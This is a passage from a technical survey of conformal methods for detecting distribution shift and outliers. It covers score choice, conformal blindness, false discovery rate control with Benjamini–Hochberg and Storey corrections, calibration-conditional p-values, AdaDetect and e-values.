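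The broadest test outside malware is of Prom, the detector that combines credibility with its own version of confidence. Its developers applied it to 13 models for five tasks in code analysis and optimisation, where new hardware or unfamiliar programs can make a model's predictions worse. Prom flagged an average of 96% of the wrong predictions. Relabelling at most 5% of the flagged inputs and updating the models brought performance close to its original level.

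The 96% is far higher than the shares of mistakes in the AURORA tests, but the two figures measure different things. Herzog and colleagues let each method flag a fixed number of apps per month, whereas Prom can flag every input that falls below its thresholds. A detector that flagged everything would find 100% of the mistakes, so such a figure means little without the number of correct predictions also flagged.

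## Choosing the score, and the shifts a score cannot see

Most of the malware evaluators took their scores from the classifier's own output, so they could only catch drift that changed that output. Holding out calibration data differently or tuning the thresholds better doesn't help if the score is the same for old and new inputs.

### Calibration adds no information

With a single calibration set, sorting inputs by p-value gives the same order as sorting them by score, except that inputs whose scores fall between the same two adjacent calibration scores become tied. The conformal step sets the threshold for a given false-alarm rate, but it can't separate inputs that the score doesn't separate.

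Researchers often measure a ranking by its AUROC, the chance that it places a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. A useless score gets 50% and a perfect one 100%. Converting a score to p-values changes its AUROC only through ties.

Using a separate calibration set for each class can change how inputs rank by strangeness. Suppose images of real cats lie within 2 units of their class centre and images of real dogs within 20. An image labeled "cat" at a distance of 5 is then stranger than one labeled "dog" at a distance of 12, although its raw score is lower. Label-conditional p-values rank the two correctly.

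Lee, Park and Kang (2026) measured how much such reordering can matter in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, using groups based on size instead of class. Their system draws a box around each object it finds in a photograph. With one calibration set for all boxes, their score had an AUROC of 74.2% on PASCAL-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. When they compared each box only with familiar boxes of similar size, the AUROC rose to 91.8%. The order within each size group stayed the same, so the whole gain came from changes in how boxes of different sizes ranked against each other.

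In their toy example, familiar small boxes score around 10 and familiar large boxes around 0. Unfamiliar boxes of either size score 2 higher, and all scores have a standard deviation of 1. When unfamiliar boxes are compared with familiar ones of the same size, the AUROC is 92%. When the sizes differ, the small box almost always scores higher, whether or not it is the unfamiliar one, so these pairs average 50%. If half of all pairs match in size, the overall AUROC is 71%. Ranking scores within each size brings it back to 92%.

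Grouping can also hurt detection, because it removes any differences between groups that helped to identify unfamiliar inputs. When Lee, Park and Kang computed their distance using the detector's raw class scores instead of an earlier layer, grouping and a further size correction lowered the AUROC from 78.0% to 76.9%.

### What each kind of score measures

| Score | An input looks strange if | An input it can miss |
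|---|---|---|
| Distance to the decision boundary | it is close to the boundary | one far from all data, deep on one side |
| Class probability | several known classes fit about equally well | one that shares a feature with a single class |
| Energy | its raw class scores are all low | one with a high raw score for some class |
| Mahalanobis distance | it is far from every class centre in the network's internal representation | one that the network represents like a known class |
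| Distance to nearest neighbours | no training example has a similar representation | the same |
| Labels of nearest neighbours | its neighbours belong to other classes | one far from all data whose neighbours agree |
| Score trained with known outliers | it resembles those outliers | a new kind of outlier |

The Android experiments with Drebin's linear classifier used the first score. Suppose each app has only two features and the classifier's boundary is the vertical axis, with malicious apps on the right. All 99 malicious calibration apps lie within 2 units of (3, 0), and half of them are less than 3 units from the boundary. The classifier calls each of the following new apps malicious.

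| New app | Distance to boundary | p-value | Distance to (3, 0) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| (3, 50) | 3 | about 0.5 | 50 | 0.01 |
| (100, 0) | 100 | 1 | 97 | 0.01 |

The app at (100, 0) is nothing like the calibration apps, but boundary distance gives it the highest possible p-value because every calibration app is closer to the boundary. This score measures how hard an app is to classify, and this one is very easy. Flagging apps unusually far from the boundary would catch it but still miss (3, 50), which differs from ordinary malware only in a direction parallel to the boundary. A real linear detector with 10,000 features has 9,999 independent directions like that, because its score depends on a single weighted sum of the features.

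### Class probability and energy

The energy score takes into account how large the raw class scores are, which the softmax ignores:

$$E = -\log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

The cat has raw scores of 10 and 6, and the cactus has raw scores of −6 and −10. The softmax gives both images the same probabilities, but their energies are about −10 and 6, so the cactus is far stranger by energy. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also attributes an advantage of raw class scores to the information that the softmax compresses.

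Energy can't recover information that the network lost before it computed the raw scores. *CORE* (2026) explains that these scores reflect only the part of the internal representation that the classifier uses. For instance, a network with 2,048 internal features and 1,000 classes has at least 1,048 independent directions in which the representation can move without changing any raw score.

Li and colleagues found an extreme case in photographs of striped textures, which aren't among ImageNet's classes. Scores based on the network's output separated these photographs from familiar images about as well as chance.

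They found similar failures in BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right on 96.3% of familiar sentence pairs. At a threshold that passed 95% of these, more than 95% of pairs from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, both unfamiliar datasets, also passed. The SNLI result may be harmless, because the task is the same and only the sentences differ. The QNLI result is more worrying, because the task there is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and BART's three labels can't express that.

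### Distances inside the network

Other scores compare an input's internal representation $z$ with those of familiar examples. One option is the distance to the nearest training examples. Another is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre:

$$\min_c\, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the centre of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how much familiar examples vary in each direction. If the examples have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, moving 5 units from the centre adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction and 25 in the second.

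Lee, Park and Kang compared several scores on the same detector design, trained once on PASCAL-VOC and once on BDD100K, a dataset of driving scenes. The unfamiliar objects came from a third dataset, MS-COCO. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar objects that were not flagged when the threshold flagged 5% of familiar ones.

| Score | AUROC, everyday photographs | Missed | AUROC, driving scenes | Missed |
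|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 83.2% | 72.0% | 75.9% | 80.8% |
| Energy | 83.6% | 57.4% | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.0% | 96.9% | 88.1% | 57.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.7% | 60.3% | 90.1% | 42.5% |
| Their method, PLUM | 91.5% | 44.2% | 95.1% | 24.4% |

Mahalanobis distance did barely better than chance on everyday photographs but beat both output-based scores on driving scenes. Energy and class probability had almost the same AUROC, but energy missed far fewer objects at the 5% threshold, which matters more to someone using such a threshold.

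PLUM also uses a Mahalanobis distance, but it groups boxes by size and by whether they touch the image border, and uses an earlier layer of the network. The later layers serve only to recognise the known classes, so they need not preserve what makes an unknown object different. On everyday photographs, using the earlier layer instead of the last hidden one raised the AUROC by 15.7 percentage points, and grouping alone raised it by 6.5. Together they raised it by 34.5, from 58.5% to 93.0%, averaged over two sources of unfamiliar objects.

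Some of PLUM's success may come from differences between the image collections rather than from the objects. Lee, Park and Kang also scored boxes that contained only background, which should look alike in the familiar and unfamiliar images. PLUM still told the backgrounds apart with an AUROC of 73.5% when the unfamiliar images came from OpenImages, but its AUROC was within 6 points of chance (50%) when they came from MS-COCO.

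Li and colleagues identify two problems with distances inside a network. The first is that the network may never have learned the relevant difference. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The network represented dogs much as it did cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7%.

Second, most directions in the representation may be irrelevant to the shift. For four ImageNet models, using the unfamiliar images themselves to choose which directions to keep raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But directions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so users can't choose them in advance without knowing what will change.

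Detection improves only slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar representations, using labelled examples of both. Even with the largest model they tested, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult dataset was more than 5 points below perfect. A nonlinear method might separate examples that a linear classifier can't, so they go too far in calling this shortfall irreducible for any method that uses the same representation.

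### Deep k-nearest neighbours

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) was an early attempt to combine a network's internal representations with conformal p-values. At each layer, the method finds the 75 training examples whose representations are most similar to the new input's. A label's nonconformity score is the total number of these neighbours, across all layers, that have a different label. The method computes each label's p-value by ranking its score among those of 750 calibration images. It then predicts the label with the largest p-value, which is called the prediction's credibility.

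Papernot and McDaniel tested it on two digit-recognition networks, one trained on handwriting and the other on house numbers. The table shows average values on unfamiliar images.

| Network | Unfamiliar images | Credibility | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | Animals and vehicles | 15% | 52% |
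| House numbers | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

They conclude that credibility is better calibrated on unfamiliar inputs, but the two scores have different scales. Familiar images should have an average credibility of about 50% or more, while the softmax gave most of them over 80%. A softmax probability of 33% is therefore also unusually low. Softmax might identify the letters just as well if its probabilities were ranked against those of familiar images, and the averages can't show whether it would.

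The score also counts neighbours by label and ignores their distance. The malicious app at (100, 0) would have only malicious neighbours, so it would count as typical under this score too.

### Learning from known outliers

Some organisations already have examples of outliers, such as a bank's records of past fraud or a hospital's scans of rare tumours. The simplest way to use them is to train a classifier to separate them from normal data, then rank its output for each new input against its outputs for held-out normal examples. The limit on false alarms holds even if future outliers look nothing like the known ones.

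This approach is not always the most powerful. Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022), in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, found that a model trained on normal data alone can detect more outliers, especially when the data have many features and known outliers are scarce. They therefore combine both sources:

1. Train one model on normal examples and another on outliers, holding some of each back.
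2. Use the first model to compute a p-value $u_0$ against the held-out normal examples, and the second to compute $u_1$ against the held-out outliers.
3. Use the ratio $u_1/u_0$ as a new score, which is high for an input that fits the outliers well and the normal data badly.
4. Rank this score among those of the held-out normal examples to get the final p-value.

Suppose two bank payments both have $u_0 = 0.04$. One resembles past fraud and has $u_1 = 0.80$, so it scores 20. The other resembles neither group and has $u_1 = 0.02$, so it scores 0.5. The method gains power against familiar kinds of fraud but may lose some against new kinds. Liang and colleagues prove that it can beat ordinary conformal p-values if the known outliers are informative enough.

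The last step is necessary because the ratio isn't itself a p-value. The ranking is valid because the method computes $u_0$ for every held-out normal example just as it does for the new input, as if the two had swapped places.

Known outliers can also help choose among many models, as long as the selection rule treats the new input and the held-out normal examples alike. Trying several models and keeping the one that flags the most inputs would raise the false-alarm rate. In some simulations, a model separated outliers well but gave them the more typical scores, so ordinary p-values had no power. The method uses known outliers to detect this problem and reverse the score. On image data, the combined method often came close to the best single model chosen with hindsight, and sometimes beat it.

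How well any such score works depends on how well the known outliers represent future ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the last class. It correctly classified bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice.

When no known outliers are available for training, researchers can generate artificial ones. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) starts from the centre of a class in the network's internal representation and moves in directions in which familiar examples vary little. It stops between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the calibration scores, so that the artificial outliers are neither obvious nor indistinguishable from real data. The network is then trained to separate them from familiar examples. The calibration set can't be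 reused for the final p-values, so Karzanov and Detyniecki keep a second one for that purpose. They report better detection than earlier methods when the unfamiliar classes are similar to the known ones.

### A large shift that leaves the p-values unchanged

Even a score based on perfect knowledge of the old data can miss a large shift. In *Conformal Blindness*, Johan Hallberg Szabadváry gives an example in which a forecaster predicts a number $y$ from a number $x$. At first, the pairs $(x, y)$ come from a two-dimensional normal distribution with mean (0, 0), variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The forecaster knows this distribution and uses the true density of $y$ given $x$ as the score, which is the ideal choice for prediction. A low density counts as strange.

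Hallberg Szabadváry simulated 10,000 pairs from this distribution and then 10,000 from a shifted one. When the mean moved to (2, 2), the p-values were soon far from uniform, and a running measure of evidence against exchangeability ended above $10^{255}$. The p-values stayed uniform and the evidence never grew when the mean moved to (20, 10), even though the old and new pairs formed two completely separate clusters.

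This happens because the score depends only on the prediction error. Given $x$, the old distribution of $y$ is normal with mean $x/2$ and variance 0.75, so its density depends only on the size of $y - x/2$. The move to (2, 2) changes the scores because it raises the average error from 0 to $2 - 1 = 1$. After the move to (20, 10), the average error is still $10 - 10 = 0$ and its variance is unchanged, so the scores have exactly the same distribution as before.

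The same argument gives every mean shift that this score misses. Let $x$ and $y$ have means $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$, standard deviations $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_Y$, and correlation $\rho$.

1. The old prediction for $y$ is $\mu_Y + \rho\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}(x - \mu_X)$.
2. Move the mean by $a$ in the $x$ direction and $b$ in the $y$ direction, and leave the variances and the correlation alone. The average of $y$ rises by $b$, and the average prediction rises by $\rho\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}a$.
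3. The error keeps its old distribution exactly when the two rise equally:

$$b = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}\,a$$

The new mean can therefore be anywhere on the line through the old mean with slope $\rho\sigma_Y/\sigma_X$, which is 0.5 in the example. This is the regression line, which gives the forecaster's predictions.

The example works only if the errors are equally large at every $x$. If $y$ were harder to predict for large $x$, the typical density would change with $x$, and the move to (20, 10) could change the scores. Hallberg Szabadváry does not settle how common such undetectable shifts are, but suggests that they may be rare or impossible for flexible models such as neural networks.

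### Do the missed shifts matter?

One reply is that the shift doesn't harm the forecaster, because the prediction intervals still contain the true value at the stated rate and are no wider than before. The p-values don't reveal the shift because it doesn't affect the errors of these predictions.

This is a good reply when the p-values use the true value of $y$, as they do here. It doesn't apply to a conformal evaluator, which has only the label the classifier chose. Its p-values can stay uniform while the predictions are wrong, as with malware whose features match those of harmless apps. The reply also may not hold if the user cares about more than the predictions. A jump in $x$ from around 0 to around 20 might mean a sensor has broken.

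A different score can reveal the shift that the forecaster misses. The mean moves by a Mahalanobis distance of 20 in that case, and by only 2.3 in the case that the forecaster detects. But Mahalanobis distance also misses some shifts. If every point below the old centre moved to its mirror image above, half the space would become empty, but each point's distance to the centre would stay the same.

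Hallberg Szabadváry suggests combining several scores into one, or computing a separate p-value for each. Separate p-values need stricter thresholds to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same, which makes subtle changes harder to detect. The guarantees do not cover an adversary who shapes inputs to fit the score.

### The best score depends on the shift

If the distribution of the new inputs were known, the best score for detecting them would be the likelihood ratio $q(x)/r(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the density of the new data and $r(x)$ is the density of the old. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove in *Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values* that no conformal score detects more new inputs at the same false-alarm rate.

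A limit on false alarms restricts how much of the old data a detector can flag. Suppose two kinds of input each make up 5% of the old data, but one makes up 30% of the new data and the other 10%. Flagging either kind causes false alarms on 5% of the old data, but flagging the first catches three times as many new inputs. Its likelihood ratio is 6, compared with 2 for the other. A score based only on the old data gives no basis for choosing between them, because both are equally rare in that data.

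In an example from Li and colleagues, the old data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the new data follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The likelihood ratio is $e^{2x-2}$, which rises with $x$, so the best score is $x$. With a large calibration set and a 5% false-alarm rate, this score detects 64% of the new inputs. The distance from the old mean detects 52%, because half its false alarms come from low values. If the new mean is −2, the distance still detects 52%, but $x$ detects about one input in 7,000.

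For the forecaster's shift to (20, 10), the log-likelihood ratio is $20x - 200$. The best score for detecting this shift is therefore $x$ alone, but the forecaster's score depends only on the error $y - x/2$, which is independent of $x$.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, measure such losses with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over new inputs. They prove that reducing inputs to a score never increases the divergence, and preserves all of it only if the likelihood ratio can be computed from the score. For the shift to (20, 10), the divergence is 200 for the raw data and 0 for the forecaster's score. For the shift to (2, 2), which the forecaster detected, the divergence still falls from 2.67 to at most 0.67, a loss of at least three quarters.

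In practice, nobody knows $q$ before the new inputs arrive. A classifier trained on normal data and known outliers can estimate $q/r$, because an ideal classifier's probability of "outlier" rises with that ratio. This works only for outliers like those in the training data. Once enough new inputs have arrived, they can be used to estimate the ratio instead, although *ARC* (2026) warns that heavy tails and distribution shift make density ratios hard to estimate.

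## Screening many inputs with one calibration set

Even a good score can produce mostly false alarms when outliers are rare. Suppose a detector screens a million inputs, of which 1,000 are true outliers, and flags every input with a p-value of 0.01 or less. If it catches 90% of the outliers, it correctly flags 900 inputs. But it also flags 1% of the 999,000 familiar inputs, which adds 9,990 false alarms. Only about 8% of the 10,890 flags are correct.

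The conformal guarantee holds here, because it limits only the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags. Someone checking the flags cares more about the share of flags that are false, which depends on how common outliers are. If a tenth of the inputs were outliers, the same detector would make 90,000 correct flags and 9,000 false ones, so 91% of its flags would be correct.

A stricter threshold would help, but the best one depends on how many outliers there are and how strange they look, which nobody knows in advance.

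### Choosing the threshold from the data

The false discovery proportion is the share of false alarms among the inputs flagged in one batch, and it counts as 0 if the detector flags nothing. The false discovery rate is the average of this proportion over repeated batches and calibration sets. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the rate as roughly the share of investigation effort that is wasted.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure for limiting this rate in 1995. For $m$ inputs and a target rate $q$, it works as follows:

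1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
2. Find the largest rank $j$ for which $p_{(j)} \le jq/m$.
3. Flag the $j$ inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no rank qualifies.

Suppose we screen ten inputs with 99 calibration examples and a target of 20%. These are the six smallest p-values, and the other four are 0.41, 0.58, 0.76 and 0.93.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? | Estimated share of false flags |
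|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | yes | 10% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | no | 25% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | yes | 20% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.08 | yes | 17.5% |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.10 | no | 24% |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.12 | no | 45% |

The largest rank within its limit is 4, so the procedure flags the first four inputs, including the second, which missed its own limit.

The last column shows why the rule makes sense. If all ten inputs were familiar, we would expect 0.7 of them to have a p-value of 0.07 or less. Four do, so the estimated share of false flags is 0.7/4, or 17.5%. In *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values*, Bashari, Epstein and colleagues (2023) explain the procedure as a search for the most lenient threshold that keeps this estimate within the target.

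With a million inputs and a target of 10%, the procedure might set a threshold of 0.00006, which produces about 60 false alarms. If 600 of the 1,000 outliers still have p-values that low, the detector flags 660 inputs, about 91% of them correctly, but it misses 400 outliers instead of 100.

The estimate treats every input as familiar, so the procedure flags too few inputs when outliers are common. If 80% of the inputs are familiar, a target of 20% limits the actual rate to 16%. A correction by the statistician John Storey estimates the familiar share from the large p-values, since few outliers should have those. In the table, three p-values are above 0.5. The correction adds one to this count and divides by the five we would expect if all ten inputs were familiar, which gives 0.8. The procedure then runs with a target of 20%/0.8, or 25%. This raises the fifth limit to 0.125, so the procedure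 flags the fifth input too.

The limit on the false discovery rate applies to each batch separately. In a batch without outliers, any flag makes the false discovery proportion 100%, so a 10% target means at most a 10% chance of flagging anything. Suppose a company screens 100 batches, of which 90 are clean and ten contain one outlier that the detector always catches. About nine clean batches may produce a false alarm, so nearly half of all the flags could be false even though every batch meets its 10% target.

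### One calibration set affects every p-value

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent p-values, but conformal p-values from one calibration set are not independent. If the set happens to contain few high scores, the p-values for all new inputs come out too small.

Bates and colleagues show that, if scores have no ties, the correlation between the p-values of two familiar inputs is exactly $1/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration examples. With 999 examples this is only about 0.001, but a test that adds up evidence from $m$ inputs also adds up the correlations between all their pairs, which multiplies the variance of the total by about $1 + m/n$.

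This is enough to invalidate Fisher's method, which combines p-values into one test of whether a batch contains any outliers. The method adds up $-2\log p$ over all inputs and compares the total with what independent p-values would give. Bates and colleagues prove that if there are three times as many inputs as calibration examples, and both numbers are large, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is about 72% or more. A corrected version of the test brings the average rate back to 5%.

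The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate under this dependence. Bates and colleagues prove that the p-values are positively dependent in a strong sense, meaning that a larger p-value for one familiar input makes larger p-values for the other inputs more likely. An earlier theorem by Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli covers such p-values, so the false discovery rate is still at most $q$ times the share of familiar inputs. In clean batches, for example, this dependence does little harm because false alarms that tend to occur together affect fewer batches, and each affected batch counts only once, however many false alarms it has.

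Storey's correction can fail when p-values are positively dependent, but Bates and colleagues prove that it works with split conformal p-values. Their proofs require the familiar inputs to be independent of each other and of the calibration data, though the outliers may depend on one another. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, note that full and cross-conformal p-values generally lack the form of positive dependence that split conformal p-values have, so it is unclear whether the procedure controls the false discovery rate with them.

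### The false alarm rate of the set in use

All these guarantees are averages over calibration sets. For a single fixed threshold $\alpha$, we can calculate exactly how much the false alarm rate varies between sets. Assume the examples are independent and their scores have no ties, and let $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$.

1. A new input has a p-value of at most $\alpha$ exactly when fewer than $k$ calibration scores are at or above its own. In other words, the detector flags it if it scores higher than the $k$-th highest calibration score.
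2. For each calibration score $s_i$, let $U_i$ be the probability that a fresh familiar input scores higher than $s_i$. The actual false alarm rate is the value of $U_i$ that belongs to the $k$-th highest score.
3. Each $U_i$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the score, because a familiar input is equally likely to fall in the top 1% of its distribution, the next 1%, and so on.
4. The highest scores have the smallest $U_i$, so the false alarm rate is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ independent uniform numbers. This follows a known distribution:

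$$\text{false alarm rate} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k)$$

Its mean is $k/(n+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$, and its variance is

$$\frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2\,(n+2)}.$$

With 999 calibration examples and a threshold of 0.01, $k$ is 10. The false alarm rate then averages 1%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. The table shows how this changes with the size of the calibration set.

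| Calibration examples | Mean rate | Standard deviation | Rate that one set in ten exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 0.99 points | 2.3% |
| 999 | 1% | 0.31 points | 1.4% |
| 9,999 | 1% | 0.10 points | 1.13% |
| 99,999 | 1% | 0.03 points | 1.04% |

Screening more inputs doesn't reduce this variation, because every input is compared with the same calibration set. With an unlucky set of 999 examples, a detector that should raise 10,000 false alarms per million familiar inputs may raise more than 14,000, and it will keep doing so until someone recalibrates it.

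The spread relative to the target is roughly $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, so it depends on how many calibration examples lie beyond the threshold. It is therefore about the same for a threshold of 0.001 with 9,999 calibration examples as for a threshold of 0.01 with 999.

### P-values that allow for an unlucky set

Bates and colleagues propose adjusted p-values with a stronger guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the calibration set is one for which

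$$P(p \le t \mid \text{calibration set}) \le t \quad \text{for all } t \text{ at once.}$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1, at least nine users in ten have p-values that are valid for their own calibration set. This guarantee is called calibration-conditional validity. Ordinary conformal p-values have marginal validity, a weaker guarantee that holds only on average.

The adjustment replaces each possible p-value $i/(n+1)$ with a larger number $b_i$. By the argument above, the true false alarm rate at the threshold $i/(n+1)$ is the $i$-th smallest of $n$ uniform numbers. Bates and colleagues choose the $b_i$ so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all of these rates are at or below their $b_i$. The $b_i$ are the same for every dataset and score, so users can compute them in advance.

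Different choices of $b_i$ satisfy this condition, and they differ most for small p-values. An adjustment based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality adds the same amount to every p-value. With 1,000 calibration examples and $\delta = 0.1$, it raises the smallest one from 0.001 to about 0.04. (The paper gives a value above 0.1, but its formula yields 0.04.) An increase this large would rule out most discoveries in a large batch. An adjustment based on an inequality by Simes raises the smallest p-value only to about 0.0046, and raises 0.025 to 0.038. A third adjustment uses simulation to keep the Simes adjustment's small increases for small p-values while raising moderate ones by less.

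Bates and colleagues measured how much the adjustment reduces the number of discoveries on benchmark data, using an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector. They repeatedly drew training sets, calibration sets of up to 2,000 examples, and test sets with 10% outliers. They targeted a false discovery rate of 20%, applied Storey's correction, and computed the adjusted p-values with the simulated version of the adjustment at $\delta = 0.1$. The table shows the 90th percentile of users' false discovery rates, which exceeds 20% if more than a tenth of users miss the target, and the average share of outliers found.

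| Dataset | 90th percentile, ordinary | 90th percentile, adjusted | Outliers found, ordinary | Outliers found, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| KDDCup99 | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Credit card | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |

On all five datasets, the ordinary p-values kept the average rate at about 20% or lower, as the theory guarantees, but the 90th percentile was above 20%. Adjusting the p-values removed almost no discoveries on the Shuttle data, where outliers are easy to find, but more than three quarters of them on Digits. This is consistent with the theory, because when there are many discoveries, the procedure uses a more lenient threshold, and the adjustment changes p-values near that threshold by a smaller factor.

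On another dataset, ALOI, both versions found essentially no outliers. The false discovery rate was well below its limit, but the detector was useless.

Testing inputs in groups can increase power. Bates and colleagues also grouped inputs into batches of ten, combined the p-values in each batch with Fisher's method, and ran the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on the batches. At a stricter target of 10%, this procedure with ordinary p-values identified 98% of the affected batches in the credit card data and 97% in Digits. This is an easier problem because an affected batch contains several outliers. A flag also doesn't show which of the ten inputs are outliers.

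### How many calibration examples are enough

The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, and the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for a single discovery among $m$ inputs is $q/m$. Flagging just one input is therefore possible only if

$$n + 1 \ge \frac{m}{q}.$$

For 1,000 inputs and a target of 10%, this takes 9,999 calibration examples.

Fewer calibration examples are needed when several inputs score higher than all of them. If $d$ inputs do, the limit is $dq/m$ and the requirement becomes $n + 1 \ge m/(dq)$. With 1,000 inputs and a 10% target, 10 such inputs require 999 calibration examples and 50 require 199.

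The requirement also means that whether an outlier is flagged can depend on how many others there are. With 199 calibration examples, no p-value can be lower than 0.005, and the limit reaches 0.005 only at rank 50. If 49 inputs are far stranger than anything in the calibration set and all the others look ordinary, the procedure flags none of them, but it would flag all 50 if there were one more strange input.

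Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, show that $m/(dq)$ is also roughly the calibration set size at which the procedure becomes as powerful as it would be with perfect knowledge of the familiar distribution, where $d$ is the number of outliers that such knowledge would reveal. Their proof leaves a constant factor open, but their simulations suggest it is about 1. They also prove that no other procedure can do much better in general, because when the calibration set is much smaller than the number of inputs, no method can both control the false discovery rate and always match the power of perfect knowledge.

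When outliers are common, very few calibration examples can be enough. In some of Mary and Roquain's simulations, five or ten examples gave as much power as perfect knowledge would. They also describe a search for faint galaxies that used about 3.3 million reference values to screen a similar number of candidates.

The calibration-conditional adjustment requires more calibration examples. With the Simes version and $\delta = 0.1$, the smallest possible p-value is about $4.6/n$, so a single discovery among 1,000 inputs at the 10% level requires about 46,000 examples instead of 9,999.

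### Limits for the batch at hand

Even with a typical calibration set, the share of false alarms in one batch can be far from its average. Suppose a detector uses 1,000 calibration examples to screen 1,000 familiar inputs at a threshold of 0.01. The expected number of false alarms is about 10, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. Random variation in the calibration set contributes about as much to this spread as random variation in the batch.

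*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* gives an upper limit on the actual proportion of false flags, which holds with a chosen probability such as 90%. Without ties, the ranks of familiar inputs among the calibration examples follow the same distribution for every dataset and score, so they can be simulated with random numbers. The method simulates many batches, counts how many familiar inputs fall below each threshold, and draws a curve that 90% of the batches never exceed. If the curve is at 18 false alarms for some threshold and the detector flags 60 inputs there, the upper limit on the proportion of false flags is 30%.

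Two refinements tighten the limit on false alarms. The first uses the large p-values to bound how many of the inputs can be familiar. The second uses a tight limit at a strict threshold to improve the limits at more lenient ones, because flagging ten more inputs can add at most ten false alarms.

Because the limit holds at every threshold at once, users can look at the results before choosing a threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure doesn't allow this. In the paper's drug-discovery experiment, a simulated analyst starts with a target of 5% and raises it in steps of 5 percentage points until the procedure selects at least 5% of the candidates. The final target was often below the true proportion of false selections, while the new limit consistently stayed above it.

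In a separate simulation with a 90% guarantee, the limit held at all thresholds in 96 of 100 runs. Because the limit is designed to hold at every threshold, it may be much higher than necessary for a user who needs only one.

### Learning the score from the inputs themselves

So far the score has come from a model trained before the new inputs arrived. Marandon and colleagues propose AdaDetect, which also learns from the batch it screens:

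1. Divide the familiar examples into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Mix the calibration set with the new inputs, without marking which are which.
3. Train a classifier to tell the training set from the mixture.
4. Use the classifier's probability of "mixture" as the score, then compute p-values against the calibration set and run the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

In one of their examples, the familiar images are handwritten 4s and the batch contains both 4s and 9s. The classifier can't separate the familiar 4s from those in the batch, but a good classifier learns to give high scores to the 9s because they occur only in the batch. The p-values are valid because training treats calibration examples and new inputs alike.

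It may seem a problem that most of the mixture is familiar. But let $w$ be the familiar share of the mixture and $\Lambda(x)$ the likelihood ratio between outliers and familiar inputs, which is the best possible score. The ratio between the densities of the mixture and the training set is then

$$w + (1-w)\,\Lambda(x).$$

This rises with $\Lambda(x)$, so an ideal classifier ranks inputs in the best possible order without any labelled outliers. A real classifier needs enough outliers in the batch to learn from, and may learn little if only five of 1,000 inputs are outliers. It also has to be retrained for each batch.

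Unlike the integrative method of Liang and colleagues, AdaDetect needs no known outliers.

### Averaging over several splits

The flagged inputs may change with the random division of the familiar data into training and calibration sets. Averaging p-values over several divisions can reduce this variation, but it weakens the guarantee by a factor of 2, as in cross-conformal prediction.

Bashari and colleagues average e-values instead. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the input is familiar, so a large e-value is evidence that the input is an outlier. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, no matter how they depend on each other. A version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values flags the $j$ inputs with the largest e-values, where $j$ is the largest rank at which the $j$-th largest e-value is at least $m/(jq)$. This procedure controls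 the false discovery rate under any form of dependence among the e-values.

For each split, the method first runs a stricter Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to find a score threshold $t$. Each input then gets

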